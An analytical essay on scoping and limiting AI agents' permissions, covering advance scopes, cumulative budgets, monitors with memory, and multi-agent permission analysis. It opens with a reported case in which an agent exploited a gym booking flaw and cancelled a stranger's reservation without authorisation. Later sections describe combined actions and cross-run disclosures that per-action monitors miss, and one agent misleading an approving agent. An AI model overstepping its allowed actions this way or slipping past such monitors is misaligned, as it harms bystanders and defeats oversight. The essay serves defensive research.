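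An agent can exceed a simple request, as in a case ABC News reported in Australia on 10 August 2026. A man named Andrew was trying OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's Claude, and asked the agent to book a popular morning class at his gym. It found a weakness in the booking software and reserved places months further ahead than the gym allowed.

Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, he asked whether he could move to the top. To test whether it could cancel other people's reservations, the agent cancelled the one held by the person in first place, and this worked. When Andrew asked it to undo the cancellation, it couldn't. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that he took first place, but the agent's message, quoted in Engadget's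 *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, puts him third. The public account comes largely from Andrew, and neither Anthropic nor the software's developer has confirmed the details.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) linked the case to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. ASD repeated its advice to give agents only low-risk tasks, but booking a gym class seems low-risk. Engadget asks whether Andrew should have told the agent not to hack anything or remove anyone from the list, and calls such an instruction "awfully specific".

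A list of permitted actions would have made that instruction unnecessary. If the scope had allowed the agent only to view classes and book one place for Andrew, it would have excluded cancelling a stranger's reservation, even if nobody had foreseen the flaw. Andrew only asked for information about the waiting list, so his question gave no reason to allow any changes.

The early bookings are harder to exclude because they used the permitted operation for the right person, and only the dates were wrong. IBTimes UK reports that the website displayed the booking limits but the underlying system didn't enforce them. Andrew could easily have left the date out of his scope, assuming the gym would refuse an early booking. The case therefore supports using advance scopes to exclude whole kinds of action, but it also shows that the people who write them rely on rules they may not think to write down.

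It also shows a problem with deriving a scope from what a task needs. Moving up a full waiting list may require removing someone, so a classifier trained only to predict necessary permissions could learn to allow the cancellation. *SkillScope* (2026) avoids this problem by treating an action as over-privileged if it is unnecessary for the task or falls outside the authority that the request conveys. The cancellation falls outside that authority even if the task requires it.

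### A trial of advance scopes

A trial on several hundred real operations requests could settle much of this dispute. Half would name the action, such as a restart, and half would ask for a diagnosis and repair. An engineer and a model would each write a scope from the request alone. The assistant would then do the work in a copy of the company's systems, while software logged calls outside the scopes without blocking them. The requesters, who would not see either scope, would mark the calls they would have approved.

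Writing the diagnostic scopes in advance would be practical if they missed needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and rarely allowed unwanted calls. If most diagnoses needed more permissions, the company would have to expand scopes through approvals, and the trial should count how often those approvals would interrupt the engineer. A second group could use a prompt like one from *OverAct* (2026), which tells an agent to ask one clarifying question if the request leaves its choice of tools unclear. That would show whether better requests solve the problem or the missing facts emerge only during the work.

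### Permitted steps that exceed a budget

Even a correct list of permitted actions may not limit their combined effect. Suppose the invented company has a monthly budget of $3,000 for its services, and each copy of a service costs $200 a month. The six copies already running cost $1,200 a month. A fixed policy allows the assistant to add one copy at a time to any slow service.

One night, a database fault slows billing. The assistant adds a copy, finds no improvement and adds another ten minutes later. Each call names a permitted operation and service and adds only one copy. After *k* additions, the monthly cost is

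1,200 + 200*k*.

The first nine additions use the whole budget, and the tenth, made 90 minutes after the first, exceeds it even though it looks the same as the others. After 72 additions, in just under 12 hours, the company would be spending $15,600 a month.

Limiting each service to five copies wouldn't solve the problem, because six services with five copies each would cost $6,000. A limit of two copies each would keep the cost to $2,400, but billing could never have a third copy, even when the budget could cover it. The company needs a check that counts all the copies together.

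Defenders of per-action checks can reply that the policy was too loose. If each approval limits both the number of uses and the cost of each use, then

total cost ≤ sum of (maximum uses × maximum cost per use).

This works for the billing restart, which the engineer approved once. It works less well for an assistant that runs all month, because limits low enough to keep the worst case acceptable may block ordinary work. It also assumes that harm can be added up.

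### Why the survey calls this a principal gap

Information can't be totalled the way spending can. Surapani and colleagues identify two principal gaps, runtime enforcement and limits on combined actions. On the second, they are mainly concerned with combining information rather than spending. An agent with permission to read each of a set of records, tickets, messages and code changes could infer commercially sensitive facts from them together. In the invented company, a list of unpatched servers and a staff rota might each be harmless to share with a contractor, but together they could show which vulnerable server nobody will be watching on Saturday.

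Researchers have long known of a similar problem in databases, where someone can work out a protected value from several permitted queries. The usual defences, such as restricting queries or adding noise to the answers, don't transfer easily to agents that combine different kinds of text. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits how much information an agent uses in total, based on its original task. Such a limit would also make agents less useful, because people use them to draw conclusions from several sources.

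### What a check with memory can catch

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a cumulative limit on what an agent running Qwen3-30B could disclose from a calendar. Each disclosure was permissible by itself, but together they could exceed what the user had agreed to share. This happened in 22 of 60 runs without a guard, and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose. A guard that kept a running total prevented all such failures and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

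This is good evidence that checking actions individually is not enough, and that a running total can fix this when the software is programmed to count the right thing. But the test covered only one synthetic task. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the size of the benefit depends on the model.

Pandey and colleagues also prove that some violations are invisible to any monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. In their example, an assistant may share when its user is free but not why she is busy. It offers slot 10 when her busy slot is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when the same slot is a confidential interview. Both offers are acceptable, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm has to allow them. Detecting that the choice varied with the hidden reason requires comparing the two runs.

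The researchers asked nine models to judge such runs one action at a time. Eight never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked slightly more often than it did in a harmless control. When they showed the models both runs together, eight detected the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17. The result applies to disclosures that depend on information the agent shouldn't use, but not to the scaling budget, because one run's record contains every addition.

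### Permissions spread over several agents

If the company divides its assistant into several agents, the combined effect may also depend on how they influence one another. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to look for dangerous combinations before the agents run. He arranges a company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments, then gives each pair of resources a distance:

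distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth of the smallest part of the tree that contains both, and *F* rises from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. In his example, two sensitive resources in finance and engineering, which share a division at depth 1, are 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.219 apart.

Next, the method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. It keeps the arrow only if the agents' permissions span a minimum distance that the company chooses. It then follows the arrows to look for three patterns.

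| Pattern | How it could arise in the invented company |
|---|---|
| An agent that approves access can influence the agent that uses it | A planning agent approves a deletion and writes the ticket that leads a storage agent to carry it out |
| An agent that wants access can influence the agent that approves it | A repair agent writes the incident summary on which an approval agent relies |
| Connected agents reach areas that policy keeps apart | A staging agent writes to a queue that a production agent reads |

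Parisel applies the method to an invented company with ten agents. The method flags two pairs, one for each of the first two patterns, although all four agents are within the individual limit of 0.5. In one pair, an agent seeking a release writes the evidence that the other agent reads before deciding. A review that checks each agent's permissions separately could easily miss this.

The example shows that the method can find such a pair, but not how often its warnings would be correct in a real company. Parisel acknowledges that the method ignores time, sequences of actions and financial loss, so it would not detect the repeated scaling. It also measures the distance between resources without considering what an agent does to them, so reading a file and deleting it are zero distance apart.

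The distance threshold can also hide the problem the method is meant to find. The method flags the release pair partly because the deciding agent can also read an engineering policy far from the finance resources. If the company removed that permission, the largest relevant distance would fall from about 0.219 to 0.055, below the threshold, and the warning would disappear, even though the requesting agent could still mislead the deciding agent through the same evidence.

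### Budgets, rate limits and separated duties

A budget is the most direct fix for the scaling example. *AGATE* (2026) describes a ledger in which each approval can have an expiry date and limits on the total amount and number of uses. The software deducts from these limits when it approves a request, before the tool runs, and refuses the request if it can't determine the amount. The company would have to supply the price of a copy, since the scaling call contains only a number of copies. It would also need one shared budget, because separate approvals for billing and login could each stay within their limits but together exceed $3,000.

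With such a budget, the assistant could add nine copies but not a tenth. If a real surge in customers required the tenth, the refusal would be a false denial, and somebody would have to decide whether to spend more.

A rate limit is simpler but only slows the damage. If the company allowed one addition an hour, the assistant would exceed the budget after nine hours instead of 90 minutes. The delay helps if an engineer gets an alert and investigates in the meantime. Over a 30-day month, the limit would still allow 720 additions.

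Separation of duties means that one person or program proposes an action and another approves it. It would help with scaling only if the approver knew the running total, since each request for one more copy looks reasonable on its own. The approver must also be able to check the evidence independently. In Parisel's release example, the duties are formally separate, but the requester controls part of what the approver reads. The invented company's approval agent should therefore get its figures directly from the monitoring system.

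Noyan's study also tests a ban on risky combinations of permissions. One rule removes an agent's ability to send web requests if it can also read the database, with an exception for a department that needs both. When applied after the RoBERTa classifier, the rules had no effect because the classifier had never granted a forbidden pair. Without the classifier, they reduced three departments' risk-weighted permissions by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

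Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair. The rules removed one of the two only because the department's standard set contained both. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only after the agent has used the first. In principle, this would avoid most of these false denials, but he didn't test it. Neither version would stop the repeated scaling, because it uses the same permission every time.

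### Data on combined effects

Companies could measure how often individually permitted calls add up to harm by replaying several months of agent logs. Before looking at each task's outcome, they would set limits on its total spending, data disclosed and services affected. They would then count the tasks that exceeded a limit even though every call passed its own check, and ask the people responsible which of those totals they would have approved. If almost no harmful totals appeared across varied tasks, including some during outages and attacks, individual checks might be enough. Otherwise, a live trial could compare individual checks alone with the same checks plus a shared budget, and report the harm prevented and the false denials.

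Logs of single runs would miss the disclosures that Pandey and colleagues describe. Testers would need to change only a fact that the agent shouldn't use, and repeat each task enough times to distinguish that fact's influence from random variation. For several agents, they could apply Parisel's method to real permission lists, then use a test environment to try to carry out each combination it flags. A separate team that hasn't seen the warnings would also search for harmful combinations. The results would show how many warnings were false and how many working attacks the method had missed.
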